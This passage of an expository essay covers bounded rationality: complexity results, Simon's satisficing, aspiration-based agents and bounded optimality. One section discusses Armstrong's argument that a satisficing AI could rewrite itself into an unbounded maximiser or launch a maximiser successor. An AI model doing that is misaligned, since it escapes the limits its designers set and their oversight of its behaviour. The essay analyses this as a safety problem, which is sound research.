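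But many programs for approximate inference run quickly and give good answers. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that these programs do well on some inputs, whereas the models they are supposed to approximate cover every possible input. If the inputs are limited in the right way, even exact computation can be fast. For example, finding the most probable explanation is tractable when the network's "tree width", roughly a measure of how tangled its connections are, stays small. *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016) gives a similar condition for computing probabilities exactly, which also limits the number of values each variable can take. So anyone who says that an agent approximates the ideal still has to show that the agent's problems are manageable.

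All these theorems imply that a method can't be both fast and reliable on every problem in a class, but they don't imply that any particular problem is hard. A parcel robot that works in one building may never meet a difficult case, and its designer can make such cases rarer by giving it better sensors or a simpler model of the building. The first premise is much stronger for an agent that has to cope with any problem that turns up, including ones nobody prepared it for.

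Leonard Savage, who derived probabilities and utilities from preferences, drew a related distinction between small and large worlds. He thought his theory suited small worlds, where an agent can always think its decisions through before acting (Naudé, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*). In a large world, the agent can't consider some problems until they arise. The first premise is about realistic settings, which include both small and large worlds.

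### Are goals cheaper to meet?

If finding the best action takes too much computation, an obvious alternative is to require only that the agent reach its goal. Finding a way to reach the goal sometimes takes much less computation, but not always.

A computer can quickly find a route to a goal on a complete map of states. Planning programs usually work from a more compact description, which lists yes-or-no facts and actions, along with the conditions each action requires and the facts it changes. Bylander (1994) proved that in this setting, even deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete. Some restricted versions are easier, such as those where each action changes only one fact and the actions meet certain further conditions.

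In the blocks world, a standard test problem in AI planning, fulfilling a goal can take much less computation than maximising. Blocks of the same size stand on a table or on one another, and the table has room for all of them. The agent moves one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. The goal specifies which blocks should be on which. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, asked several prominent planning researchers how hard it is to find the shortest plan when the goal specifies the whole arrangement. The researchers disagreed about whether this was obviously easy or obviously hard.

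Finding the shortest plan for rearranging stacks of blocks is NP-hard, but finding a reasonably short one is easy. *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1991) gives a simple method. A block is misplaced if it, or anything beneath it, is in the wrong place. The agent first moves every misplaced block to the table, then moves them one by one into their final positions, building each stack from the bottom. Any plan has to move every misplaced block at least once, and this method moves each at most twice, so its plan is at most twice as long as the shortest.

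Suppose block A stands on C and block B stands on D, and the goal is to swap A and B. The simple method puts both on the table and then moves each to its new place, which takes four moves. Three are enough:

1. Move A to the table.
2. Move B onto C.
3. Move A onto D.

Two moves are not enough, because A can't go onto D until B has left, and B can't go onto C until A has left. One of them has to wait on the table. Gupta and Nau call this a deadlock, and they prove that the length of the shortest plan is

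$$L = m - q + r$$

where *m* is the number of blocks, *q* is the number already in their final positions, and *r* is the smallest number of extra moves to the table that will break every deadlock. In the example, *m* is 4, *q* is 2 (blocks C and D) and *r* is 1, so the shortest plan has three moves.

Finding *r* is hard when deadlocks overlap. In one of Gupta and Nau's examples, 12 blocks are misplaced and there are six deadlocks. Moving blocks A, D and G to the table breaks all six, and the best plan, which does this, has 15 moves. A planner that started with the block that breaks the most deadlocks would instead move J to the table, because J breaks three while A, D and G break two each. But each of the other three deadlocks involves only one block, A, D or G, which is in its own way. Those three blocks must therefore go to the table anyway, so any plan that also puts J there has at least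 16 moves. With many blocks, finding the smallest set of moves that breaks every deadlock is as hard as any problem in NP.

If utility is 1 for reaching the final arrangement and 0 otherwise, every plan that reaches it maximises expected utility, so maximising takes no more computation than finding such a plan. The task becomes hard when utility falls with every extra move. It also becomes hard when the goal includes a tight limit, such as "at most 15 moves", because deciding whether any plan stays within a given limit is NP-complete. An agent therefore saves computation by not caring much about the number of moves, and it can do this whether its designer writes down a goal or a utility function.

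Sometimes an agent needs a lot of computation just to reach its goal. If blocks differ in size, no block may stand on a smaller one, and only a few fit directly on the table, the shortest plan can be exponentially long. Gupta and Nau show this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg for temporary storage. The shortest solution for 30 discs has more than a billion moves, and an agent that only has to finish the puzzle must still make at least that many.

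Uncertainty removes much of the remaining advantage. Suppose the office asks for a policy that delivers the parcel with a probability of at least 90 per cent. If the robot can observe only part of its surroundings, it has to compare policies whose results depend on everything it might observe, just as it would when maximising. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* reports a 1999 proof by Madani and colleagues that, when there is no limit on the number of steps, deciding whether a good enough policy exists is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

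Lowering the required probability doesn't help in general either. An agent looking for an explanation of some evidence could settle, for example, for any combination of hypotheses whose probability is at least 10 per cent. Kwisthout and colleagues point out that finding such a combination is NP-hard for every threshold above 0 and below 1. The agent may find a good enough answer early, but it can't count on this.

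### Does a standard have to be one that agents can meet?

The second premise applies a principle from ethics, "ought implies can", to rationality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the principle with a man pinned under a ten-ton truck. A bystander can't lift the truck, so it seems wrong to say that she ought to. She ought to do something she can do, such as phone for help. The philosopher Paul Thagard similarly claimed that principles of reasoning should not demand more than human psychology allows.

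Defenders of expected utility can reply that it is a standard for judging choices, not necessarily a procedure for making them. On this view, the complexity results apply to the procedure and do not affect which action is best.

Whether this answers the premise depends on what "can" means. In Schwarz's example, somebody offers you £100 for the prime factors of 82,717 and gives you ten seconds. The answer is 181 and 457. You are able to say those numbers, so in one sense you can choose the best action, but you could only find it in time by a lucky guess. Beth can't lift the truck in either sense, which is why her case seems so clear.

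If "can" means only that the action is available, expected utility satisfies the second premise, since it never requires an action that the agent is unable to perform. The critics' conclusion depends on a stronger sense, in which the agent can also identify the action. This sense fits the factoring case, where most people would say that the silent contestant missed a chance to win £100, but few would call her irrational. Her silence is still a failure under the standard theory, because the laws of probability require her to be certain of the answer if it follows from facts she is already certain of, as it does here.

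Richard Feldman and Earl Conee reject the stronger principle, at least for beliefs. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of one of their cases, Belinda's son has committed a crime. The evidence against him is overwhelming, but she finds it too distressing to assess. Her evidence still supports believing that he is guilty. Feldman and Conee add that teachers may set a standard for an A that most students can't reach, and that some standards of artistic excellence are beyond any normal person. The encyclopedia calls these last two examples weaker, since some students do get an A, and a teacher who required a proof that 0 equals 1 would be unreasonable. It also expresses doubt that a conclusion about belief carries over to action.

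Belinda's case gives us reason to distinguish what her evidence supports from whether she deserves criticism. We can draw the same distinction for action, and say that "181 and 457" was the best thing to say without blaming the contestant for her silence. We can then keep maximising expected utility as an account of which action is best, and also accept the critic's conclusion, if calling an agent irrational is a criticism of how it used the abilities it had.

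Some philosophers defend unreachable standards as idealisations. Physics students first learn how objects move without friction or air resistance. Similarly, a theory of rationality might begin with an agent that has unlimited memory and time, then judge real agents by how closely they resemble it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that physicists later add friction and get a more accurate theory, whereas many philosophers treat their ideal agent as the finished theory. Pollock also argued that no definition of optimality lets us reasonably expect optimal plans to exist. His argument applies to open-ended planning, where every plan might allow some further improvement. It doesn't apply to the robot with ten actions and 20 steps, because one of its finitely many plans must be at least as good as the rest.

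### Guiding and judging a limited agent

An ideal can be correct and still be useless as advice. Telling chess players to play the best move doesn't help them find it. Advising agents to get as close to the ideal as they can doesn't solve the problem, because closer is not always better. Cherniak notes that people often have better things to do than keep their beliefs perfectly consistent. Someone who spent all day looking for contradictions would be closer to the ideal in that one respect, but would neglect everything else.

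It is also doubtful whether limited agents come close to the ideal in any useful sense. In *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are Epistemically Rational*, Levy (2023) calls the suggestion that the mind approximates Bayesian rationality simply mistaken, on a reasonable understanding of approximation. The results on partly observed planning raise a similar doubt about artificial agents. A fast method may work well in practice, but its designer usually can't guarantee that its choices are within any given distance of the best.

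An assessor sometimes has an easier task than the agent she is grading. In the blocks world, she can count the misplaced blocks without finding the shortest plan. Each misplaced block must be moved at least once, so if 20 are misplaced and the robot's plan has 40 moves, she knows that the plan is at most twice as long as necessary. For partly observed problems, she can run the robot many times and estimate its average score. But she often can't find out how much better the best possible policy would have done, so she doesn't know whether a low score reflects a poor robot or a hard task.

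Even when the best possible result is known, it may be unfair to judge an agent against it. Suppose ten pairs of blocks need swapping, as A and B did. The shortest plan has 30 moves and the simple method takes 40. One robot has a tiny processor that can only just run the simple method, while another has a data centre and could easily have found the shorter plan. If both take 40 moves, they miss the best plan by the same amount, but only the second has used its computing power poorly. A standard that distinguishes between them has to take account of their hardware. Bounded optimality does this by comparing an agent's program with the other programs its hardware could run.

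The opposite risk is a standard so easy to meet that it rules out almost nothing. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Cherniak proposed a "minimal rationality", on which an agent should perform some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that seem appropriate given its beliefs and desires. It should also sometimes remove some of the inconsistencies that arise among its beliefs. Human beings can do this, but an agent that removed a few inconsistencies one day a week and ignored them the rest of the time would also qualify. The philosopher Anthony Appiah doubted that such weak conditions are enough to characterise an agent at all. Cherniak answered by making the requirements depend on how memory works. The more easily an agent can recall a piece of information, the more the standard requires the agent to do with it.

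## Simon's bounded rationality

Cherniak started with an ideal standard and weakened it until people could meet it. Decades earlier, Herbert Simon had based his theory of bounded rationality on what people and animals can find out and calculate. His best-known proposal is satisficing, which means searching until one finds an option that is good enough and then taking it.

### Satisfactory and unsatisfactory outcomes

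In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon saw no evidence that people make, or could make, the calculations expected utility requires in choices of any complexity. His main simplification was to replace the scale of values with two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might regard $15,000 or more as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory. Simon called this threshold the seller's aspiration level, a term he took from psychology.

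The agent first picks out a set of satisfactory outcomes, then looks for an action whose possible outcomes all belong to that set. A chess player, for example, might look for a move that leads to a clearly won position however her opponent replies. If one reply leads to a position that isn't clearly won, she drops the move and tries another. She never has to rank the winning positions. In a rough experiment, Simon tried this method on two middle-game positions. Eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ sequences, but he had to examine fewer than 100 in each case. He noted that the method only works if a player can recognise a fair share of the won positions as won.

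An action fails Simon's test if any of its possible outcomes is unsatisfactory. The delivery robot had a 90 per cent chance of being on time by the lift and a 70 per cent chance by the ramp. Neither route passes, because the parcel may be late either way. The robot then has to lower its aspiration, for example by accepting delivery by 12.30, or look for other options, such as asking the recipient to come down. People seem to prefer looking for other options. When Simon gave some students and friends a problem in which the result depended heavily on an event they couldn't predict, they were very reluctant to stick to the options he had listed and tried to invent safer ones.

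He treated multiple goals in the same way. Somebody comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige can set an aspiration level for each, and a job is satisfactory if it reaches all of them. With aspiration levels, the robot doesn't need weights to compare route A, which was better for punctuality, with route B, which was better for the battery. Suppose the office wants at least a 75 per cent chance of meeting each goal. Route B passes, with 80 per cent for punctuality and 90 per cent for the battery, and route A fails, with 95 and 50 per cent. But if the office wants 85 per cent for both, neither route passes, and if it wants 50 per cent, both do. The office no longer has to say how much battery a punctual parcel is worth, but it must choose the levels.

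### Aspiration levels that rise and fall

Simon's agent usually examines its options one at a time and takes the first satisfactory one. Its aspiration level, the standard an option must meet to be satisfactory, rises when such options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. So an agent that starts by wanting too much will eventually find something acceptable, and one that starts by wanting too little will become choosier over a series of decisions.

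An agent can also respond to failure by looking at more options. Simon calls an agent more persistent if it mostly widens its search rather than lowering its aspirations.

The theory doesn't always predict which option the agent will take. A chess player who sees a forced mate normally plays it without checking for others, so her choice depends on which mate she notices first. Simon admitted that he had no theory of the order in which people examine their options. The house seller is easier to predict because the buyers determine the order of the offers.

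### The foraging organism

Simon shifted his focus from the agent to its environment in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956). In *Models of Environment*, Miłkowski (2016) counts the structure of the environment among the most important factors in Simon's account of bounded rationality.

The paper describes a simple organism that needs only food. It lives in a maze of branching paths, with a heap of food at a small proportion *p* of the branching points. At each point it can take any of *d* paths, and it can see *v* moves ahead. It wanders at random until it sees food, walks straight there, eats, and rests until it is hungry again. Each move brings *d^v* new points into view. If the organism can make *m* moves before it must have seen food, its chance of starving is

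$$P(\text{starvation}) = (1-p)^{\,m\,d^{v}}$$

Suppose one point in 10,000 has food, each point has ten paths, and the organism has 100 moves. If it can see three moves ahead, each move reveals 1,000 new points, and it starves about once in 22,000 searches. It starves 37 per cent of the time if it can see only two moves ahead, and 99 per cent of the time if it notices food only by stepping on it. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer version of the model, illustrates how much vision and fairly direct movement help when resources are rare.

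The organism does not compare heaps of food or plan an efficient route. If it also needs water, it can look for whatever it will run out of first, so it doesn't need a utility function to weigh food against water. Simon concluded that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but do not generally optimise.

Whether this rule is good enough depends on the environment. If food were a hundred times rarer, the organism that sees three moves ahead would starve about 90 per cent of the time. The same rule, followed perfectly, can therefore be adequate in one environment and inadequate in another.

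### What an aspiration level costs

We can compare satisficing with optimising in a simple search. Suppose a seller receives offers one at a time, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each offer costs 0.02 to see, and an offer she has refused doesn't come back. If she accepts the first offer above a threshold *t*, she gets (1 + *t*)/2 on average and sees 1/(1 − *t*) offers on average. Her expected net result is

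$$V(t) = \frac{1+t}{2} - \frac{0.02}{1-t}$$

This is highest when (1 − *t*)² = 0.04, so the best threshold is 0.8.

| Threshold | Average accepted offer | Average cost of search | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.40 | 0.575 |

A satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.6 gets a payoff only 0.05 below the optimiser's. Any level between 0.6 and 0.9 gives her at least 0.75, so she doesn't need to set it precisely. But a level of 0.95 lowers her payoff far more, because she needs 20 offers on average to find one she accepts.

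To find the threshold of 0.8, the optimiser has to know how the offers are distributed and what it costs to see each one, in the same units as the price. She also has to know that the offers are independent and that the distribution won't change. The satisficer only has to compare each offer with her aspiration level.

A satisficer who starts too high can recover by lowering her aspirations. If she begins at 0.95 and comes down by 0.05 after each refusal, her expected net result is about 0.76, compared with 0.575 if she stays at 0.95. If the market is weaker than expected and offers range only from 0 to 0.7, an optimiser who trusts her old figures and holds out for 0.8 refuses every offer and keeps paying 0.02 each time. The satisficer who lowers her aspirations still sells, with an expected net result of about 0.38. A seller who knew the new distribution would set a threshold of 0.53 and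 expect to net 0.53. Lowering her aspirations keeps the satisficer from refusing every offer, but she still pays for the offers she sees while her aspirations are too high.

### Is satisficing just optimising with search costs?

An economist might reply that the satisficer is really an optimiser. Looking for a better offer takes time and other resources, so at some point it is better to stop, and a sensible aspiration level is the threshold at which the expected gain from looking further no longer justifies the resources needed.

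The philosopher David Schmidtz, in *Rationality within Reason* (1992), describes satisficing and optimising as different rules for when to stop a search. He accepts that satisficing can serve a larger plan, since somebody who settles for a satisfactory house has more time for the rest of her life. Satisficing is harder to defend when she already has a better option. Suppose a seller with an aspiration level of 0.6 has written offers of 0.7 and 0.9. Both are good enough, so a literal satisficer could take either. An optimiser who accounts for the time and effort of searching would take 0.9, because doing so requires no further search.

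Satisficing is therefore not quite the same as optimising with search costs. But this difference does little to justify satisficing, because "good enough" gives the satisficer no reason to take 0.7 when 0.9 is available.

Simon's seller doesn't make this mistake. If several offers above his acceptance price arrive on the same day, he takes the highest. Simon also considered the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even if both prices are very satisfactory. One of his answers was that the seller may have to accept or refuse the $16,000 before he hears of the $25,000. The seller then uses his aspiration level to decide when to stop looking, and he can still choose the best of the offers he has.

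Simon agreed with the economist that we could work out the optimal degree of persistence if the value of each option and the cost of finding more were measurable in the same units. But an agent generally doesn't know these costs, and it may have no weights for comparing its goals. In an appendix to the 1955 paper, Simon derived the best acceptance price for the house on each day. This price equals the expected sale price if the seller refuses that day's offers and continues to choose optimally (which is why the threshold and the net result were both 0.80 in the example). To calculate it, the seller needs virtually complete information about the offers on all later days. He suggested that a seller without that information will start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust.

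A defender of expected utility can answer that the seller's ignorance is no obstacle in principle, because she can assign probabilities to different distributions and update them after each offer. But the best threshold then depends on every offer she has seen so far, so she has to do even more calculation to find it. Simon's reply is strongest when the agent lacks both the information and the computing power to make up for it.

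Adjusting aspirations can sometimes lead to the optimum without any such calculation. In *Case-Based Optimization*, Gilboa and Schmeidler studied an agent that repeatedly chooses among slot machines whose payoffs it doesn't know. It almost always sets its aspiration level to an average of the previous level and the best average payoff so far, but it never stops returning to a level that is a fixed amount above that best average. Even the best machine then falls short of the agent's aspiration, so the agent tries the others again and learns more about them. In the long run it chooses only machines with the highest expected payoff. This takes many repetitions, so it doesn't help someone who sells a house only once.

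Simon also accepted that we often want to know which of two procedures is more rational, and that to answer we usually need a broader criterion that covers both. We used one in the search example when we calculated that the seller's falling aspirations are worth 0.76, because the calculation required the distribution, which she doesn't know.

### Armstrong's objection

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2011) raised a different problem in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. A satisficing machine sounds safer than a maximiser because it stops when it has enough. Armstrong considers a machine that only needs its expected utility to reach a given level. If its utility is the number of paperclips and the level is 9, it can stop once it assigns a 90 per cent probability to having made ten.

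But suppose the machine can rewrite its own program. A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes takes a worse one. So unless other agents punish it for being a maximiser, a machine can expect at least as much utility after turning itself into one. If making the paperclips requires a complicated plan and rewriting the program is simple, the machine may rewrite itself and leave the planning to its successor.

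This shows only that the machine has no reason to avoid becoming a maximiser, which is less than the title claims. If it expects to reach its level whether or not it becomes one, both options are satisfactory and it can choose either.

A reader called BruceyB suggested a case in which the machine does have a reason to turn itself into a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer with a level of 9 expected paperclips, is about to go on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 paperclips or refuse them and get 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, so her expected result is 8.5, which is below her level. If she first turns herself into a maximiser, she will refuse the 9 and get 10, which raises her expected result to 9 and meets her level.

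Another reader pointed out that Sally could decide in advance to refuse the 9 and keep to her plan. Armstrong agreed, but drew the worrying conclusion that a satisficer able to choose whole strategies in this way would often behave like a maximiser without rewriting itself.

Much of the remaining discussion was about the definition. Suppose a machine can gamble on a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. The expected number is 10, so the gamble is good enough for Armstrong's machine, although it will almost certainly produce nothing. If the utility function instead stops rising at 9 paperclips, the gamble is nearly worthless. But that machine is a maximiser with a bounded utility function, and it may keep making spares for the same reason as the machine whose goal was 1,000 paperclips.

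Simon's seller applies his aspiration level to actual offers rather than to the expected utility of a plan, so he wouldn't accept the gamble either. But Armstrong's main problem still applies to him. A satisficer takes the first satisfactory option it considers, and if that option is to build or become a maximiser, the aspiration level gives it no reason to look further.

### Agents that aim for a target

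One response is to give the agent an upper limit as well as a lower one. Dima, Fischer and colleagues, including Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designed such an agent in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024). It tries to bring the expected total of some quantity into a chosen range, so it would miss its target if becoming a maximiser pushed the expected total above that range.

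Suppose an office robot fetches boxes of paper. The storeroom is always open, and the robot can take 2 or 4 boxes from it. The depot is open with probability 0.8, and the robot can take 10 or 15 boxes if it is open and none if it is closed. The robot first works backwards to find the lowest and highest expected totals for each action. For the storeroom they are 2 and 4, and for the depot 8 and 12.

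If the office wants 9 boxes on average, the robot can go to the depot, because 9 lies between 8 and 12, a quarter of the way up that range. If the depot is open, the robot moves its target to the same relative position in the new range, a quarter of the way from 10 to 15, which is 11.25. It meets this target by taking 10 boxes with probability 0.75 and 15 with probability 0.25. If the depot is closed, it gets nothing, so the expected total is 0.8 × 11.25 = 9.

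If the target is an average of 5 boxes for the office, neither trip alone can meet it, because the storeroom gives at most 4 and the depot at least 8. The robot therefore goes to the storeroom with probability 0.75 and to the depot with probability 0.25. Its new target is 4 if it goes to the storeroom and 8 if it goes to the depot. The average is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5.

Because every step preserves the average and keeps the target achievable, the robot is certain to meet any target that was achievable at the start. The proof assumes that the robot always knows its current state, that it never returns to a state it has left, and that its model of the environment is correct.

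A target for the average isn't the same as a goal, however. With a target of 5, the robot brings 4 boxes on 75 per cent of days, 10 on 20 per cent and none on 5 per cent, so it never brings exactly 5. Dima and colleagues suggest choosing actions that reduce the variation, which would help if the robot had better options.

The agent can also aim for several quantities at once. For two quantities, the algorithm uses three reference policies. Their expected results form the corners of a triangle, and the agent can reach any point inside it by mixing the policies. The designer specifies a region of acceptable results, and at each step the algorithm shifts this region, and shrinks it if necessary, to keep it within reach. The designer can express an instruction such as "buy ten apples or oranges, for at most one euro each" as a region without deciding how many oranges an apple is worth.

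The quantities can also be the probabilities of events, which brings the method closer to goals. Suppose the office wants the parcel on time with a probability of at least 85 per cent and enough battery with a probability of at least 70 per cent. Route A fails the battery condition and route B fails the parcel condition. But a robot can meet both conditions by choosing at random, taking route A between a third and half of the time and route B otherwise.

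Many policies usually meet a given target, so the designer can use other criteria to choose among them. Dima and colleagues suggest staying close to a default policy learned from people, or avoiding states from which the agent could cause disorder in its surroundings. They advise against fully optimising these criteria too, and prefer a random choice that favours actions that score better on them.

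These extra criteria matter for Armstrong's objection. A plan that has a one in a million chance of starting a maximiser that makes five million boxes, and otherwise produces none, also has an expected total of 5. The upper limit excludes a maximiser that is certain to overshoot, but the target alone doesn't exclude this plan. If the agent's lower limit is 5 and its upper limit is the highest achievable total, it starts out as an ordinary satisficer. The shrinking targets may still steer it away from maximising later.

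The design also requires the robot to work out how to maximise, since it needs the policies with the highest and lowest expected totals to find the range for the boxes. Simon's agents satisfice because they can't find the best option, whereas this robot finds it and then aims for something else.

### Judging the process of choice

Simon gave his fullest account of the difference between an action and the thinking behind it in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976). Behaviour is substantively rational when it is "appropriate to the achievement of given goals" under the conditions the agent faces. It is procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. We need to know the agent's goals and environment to judge substantive rationality, and we also need to know how the agent reached its decision to judge procedural rationality.

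Simon's example is the cheapest diet that provides enough of every nutrient. Given the prices and contents of the available foods, substantive rationality requires the cheapest adequate diet, whoever is choosing. Procedural rationality concerns the method of finding it. For some problems there is no practical method. In the travelling salesman problem, there is always a shortest route through the cities, but Simon thought that computers would never be able to find it when there were many cities. He was too pessimistic, since by 2006 researchers had found a provably shortest tour of 85,900 points. But the computation took more than a century of processor time, so anyone who needs a route soon still needs a quick way to find a good one.

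A person can also show one kind of rationality without the other in a simple task. Suppose people must guess the next symbol in a random sequence that is 70 per cent X and 30 per cent O. Always guessing X is right 70 per cent of the time. Most people look for a pattern instead and guess X about 70 per cent of the time, so they are right only about 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The only exceptions Simon knew of were some well-known game theorists. Looking for patterns is a reasonable way to approach an unfamiliar sequence, although it is the wrong response if the sequence is random.

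Simon also returned to the claim that satisficing is optimising with a cost of computation. He granted that it can be formally described that way, but argued that the practical problem has changed from saying what the best solution would be to designing a method that can find a reasonable one. His example was a rule that he and three colleagues had devised for setting a factory's production. They assumed that costs followed a quadratic function, which let them calculate an exact optimum with little effort and little data. They didn't believe the function was exactly right, and hoped only that the model's optimum would be a good decision in the factory. Simon counted this as satisficing, along with searching a more realistic model for a satisfactory solution. That makes the term very broad, since it includes optimising a simplified problem.

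A standard based on goals overlaps with the 1955 paper, because a satisfactory outcome is a condition that the agent either meets or fails to meet. Unlike procedural rationality, such a standard does not assess how the agent deliberates. Suppose two robots take the lift, one after weighing its options and the other after tossing a coin. They are equally likely to deliver on time, so they are equally rational by a standard based on goals, even though only the first deliberated well.

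This difference may not matter on any one day to an office that wants its parcels delivered. It matters more when the office wants to predict how the robots will do in another building, where the coin toss may come out differently and checking will still be useful.

Simon's definition does not specify what makes deliberation appropriate. He looked to the mathematics of computation, which compares methods by the time they need, and to studies of how experts think. Neither determines how much better a solution has to be to justify another hour of computing.

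## Optimising when thinking has a cost

Simon's satisficer avoids most of the calculation that expected utility requires. Other researchers keep expected utility and count the time and effort of thinking among the agent's costs. Leonard Savage asked in 1967 whether his own theory could do this or whether it would lead to paradox, in a passage that Lipman (1991) quotes in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*. Suppose somebody has to bet on a distant digit of π. The digit follows from things she already knows, so the theory requires her to bet on the right one, even if computing it costs more than the prize.

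If the prize is £100, a guess is worth £10, because it wins one time in ten. Computing the digit makes the prize certain, so she should compute it if that costs less than £90 and otherwise guess. The statistician I. J. Good named this approach type II rationality in 1971. Russell and Subramanian report in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that he used the term for maximising expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs", and distinguished it from type I rationality, which is maximising expected utility as if thinking were free.

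### The value of a computation

Lipman gives an example in which an agent can take either $100 or a bet that pays $200 if a particular 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. If she thinks the two cases equally likely, the bet is also worth $100 on average. If she tests the number first, she can take the $100 when it is prime and the bet when it isn't, which raises her average to $150. If the test costs $10 in time and effort, its net value is $40. If it costs $60, its net value is −$10 and she should choose without it.

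In general, the value of a computation *c* is the expected improvement in the action chosen, minus the cost of the computation and the delay:

$$\text{value}(c) = E\Big[\max_a EU(a \mid \text{result of } c)\Big] - \max_a EU(a) - \text{cost}(c)$$

A computation is worth doing only if it might change what the agent does. If the agent were 90 per cent sure that the number wasn't prime, the second option would be worth $180 on average. Testing the number first would raise this to $190, so she should pay at most $10 for the test. If she were certain, she should pay nothing, because the test couldn't change her choice.

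An agent that can keep thinking has to decide when to stop. Suppose a delivery robot has a rough plan worth 60 and can improve it before setting off. Each second of planning halves the gap between the plan's value and 100, but the delay subtracts 4 from the robot's overall score.

| Seconds of planning | Value of the plan | Cost of delay | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 1 | 80 | 4 | 76 |
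| 2 | 90 | 8 | 82 |
| 3 | 95 | 12 | 83 |
| 4 | 97.5 | 16 | 81.5 |
| 5 | 98.75 | 20 | 78.75 |

The third second of planning adds 5 to the plan's value, more than the 4 lost to delay, but the fourth adds only 2.5. So the robot should set off after three seconds, although its plan is still getting better. If each second of delay lost the robot 12, it should set off after one.

Judging each second of planning separately doesn't always work. If the robot spent the first second loading a map, its plan would be no better afterwards, so a robot that looked only one second ahead would never start planning. The robot has to compare whole sequences of computations, which takes more thinking.

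### Four notions of rationality

Russell and Subramanian distinguish four notions of rationality:

- A perfectly rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility at every moment, given its information. Because thinking takes time, no real agent can do this in any environment that isn't trivial.
- A calculatively rational agent eventually finds the action that would have been right when it started thinking. A chess program may find the right move and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long.
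- A metalevel rational agent carries out the best combination of computations and action for each decision.
- A bounded-optimal agent runs the program that does best on its hardware.

They treat Good's type II rationality as metalevel rationality, though they allow that he may have meant something else. Suppose a chess program has a fixed time for each move. On their reading, the program is type II rational if it examines the positions that lead it to the best move any search could find in that time. But the program doesn't know in advance which positions those are, and finding out may take longer than choosing a move. Good proposed a fairly simple procedure for controlling the search, which was nearly practical but far from optimal.

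Over thousands of games, a procedure that uses little computation but sometimes picks the wrong search may well score higher than one that makes fewer mistakes but uses more computation. Russell and Subramanian therefore compare whole programs, since the first procedure is hard to justify for a single move.

### The best program for a machine

Let *M* be a machine and *L_M* the set of programs it can run. The designer lists the environments in which the agent may have to work, with a probability *p(E)* for each, and a utility function *U* for what happens there. The bounded-optimal program is

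$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} V(l, M), \qquad V(l, M) = \sum_{E} p(E)\, U(\text{history when } M \text{ runs } l \text{ in } E)$$

This formula has no separate penalty for thinking. If the robot plans for too long, the parcel arrives late and the utility of the history falls. The designer avoids having to measure thought and results in the same units, which Simon considered a serious obstacle, but she still needs to know how much a delay matters.

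A perfectly rational agent implements the agent function with the highest value of all, even if no program on its machine could compute it in time. Russell and Subramanian contrast this with the best a machine can actually do, using the example of tournament chess on a computer with eight megabytes of program memory. A program that searches every line to the end would find the best move, but it would lose on time. The memory can hold a finite number of different programs, though more than 2^67,000,000, so at least one of them has the highest expected score under tournament conditions. The machine can therefore meet the standard of running the best program available to it.

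### Sorting letters against the clock

Russell and Subramanian apply the definition to a machine that sorts letters into bins by postcode. It must sort each letter before the next one arrives, and it has several neural networks for reading the postcode. The slower networks are more accurate.

If the arrival time of the next letter is known exactly, the best program runs the most accurate network that can finish in time. If there is no deadline but every second carries the same penalty, the best program runs the network with the highest accuracy minus total time penalty, just as the delivery robot chose the highest net value.

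When the next letter's arrival time is uncertain, it may be better to run several networks in turn. Suppose a quick network takes 2 seconds and is right 60 per cent of the time, while a slow one takes 5 seconds and is right 90 per cent of the time. The letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. A correctly sorted letter is worth 1 and any other result is worth 0.

The quick network alone finishes in time with probability 0.8, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The slow network alone has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If the machine runs the quick network first and then the slow one, it has only the quick answer if the letter arrives between 2 and 7 seconds, and the slow answer after that. Its expected utility is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.57 on the same hardware.

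In Russell and Subramanian's mail-sorting simulation, the designer could choose from 40 networks with different running times. At the most productive rate, about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7 per cent better than the best single network. The sequence's advantage grew as the arrival times became less regular. They cite an existing sorter that used a single network.

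### Allowing for a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality depends on every detail of the hardware, so a small change to the processor may change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program *l* meets it if there are fixed numbers *k* and *n*₀ such that

$$V^*(l, kM, n) \ge V^*(l', M, n) \quad \text{for every program } l' \text{ and every } n > n_0$$

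Here *n* measures the complexity of the environment, *V\** is the program's worst result in environments of that complexity, and *kM* is the same machine but *k* times faster. So, given a fast enough machine, the program does at least as well in complex environments as any other program does on the original machine.

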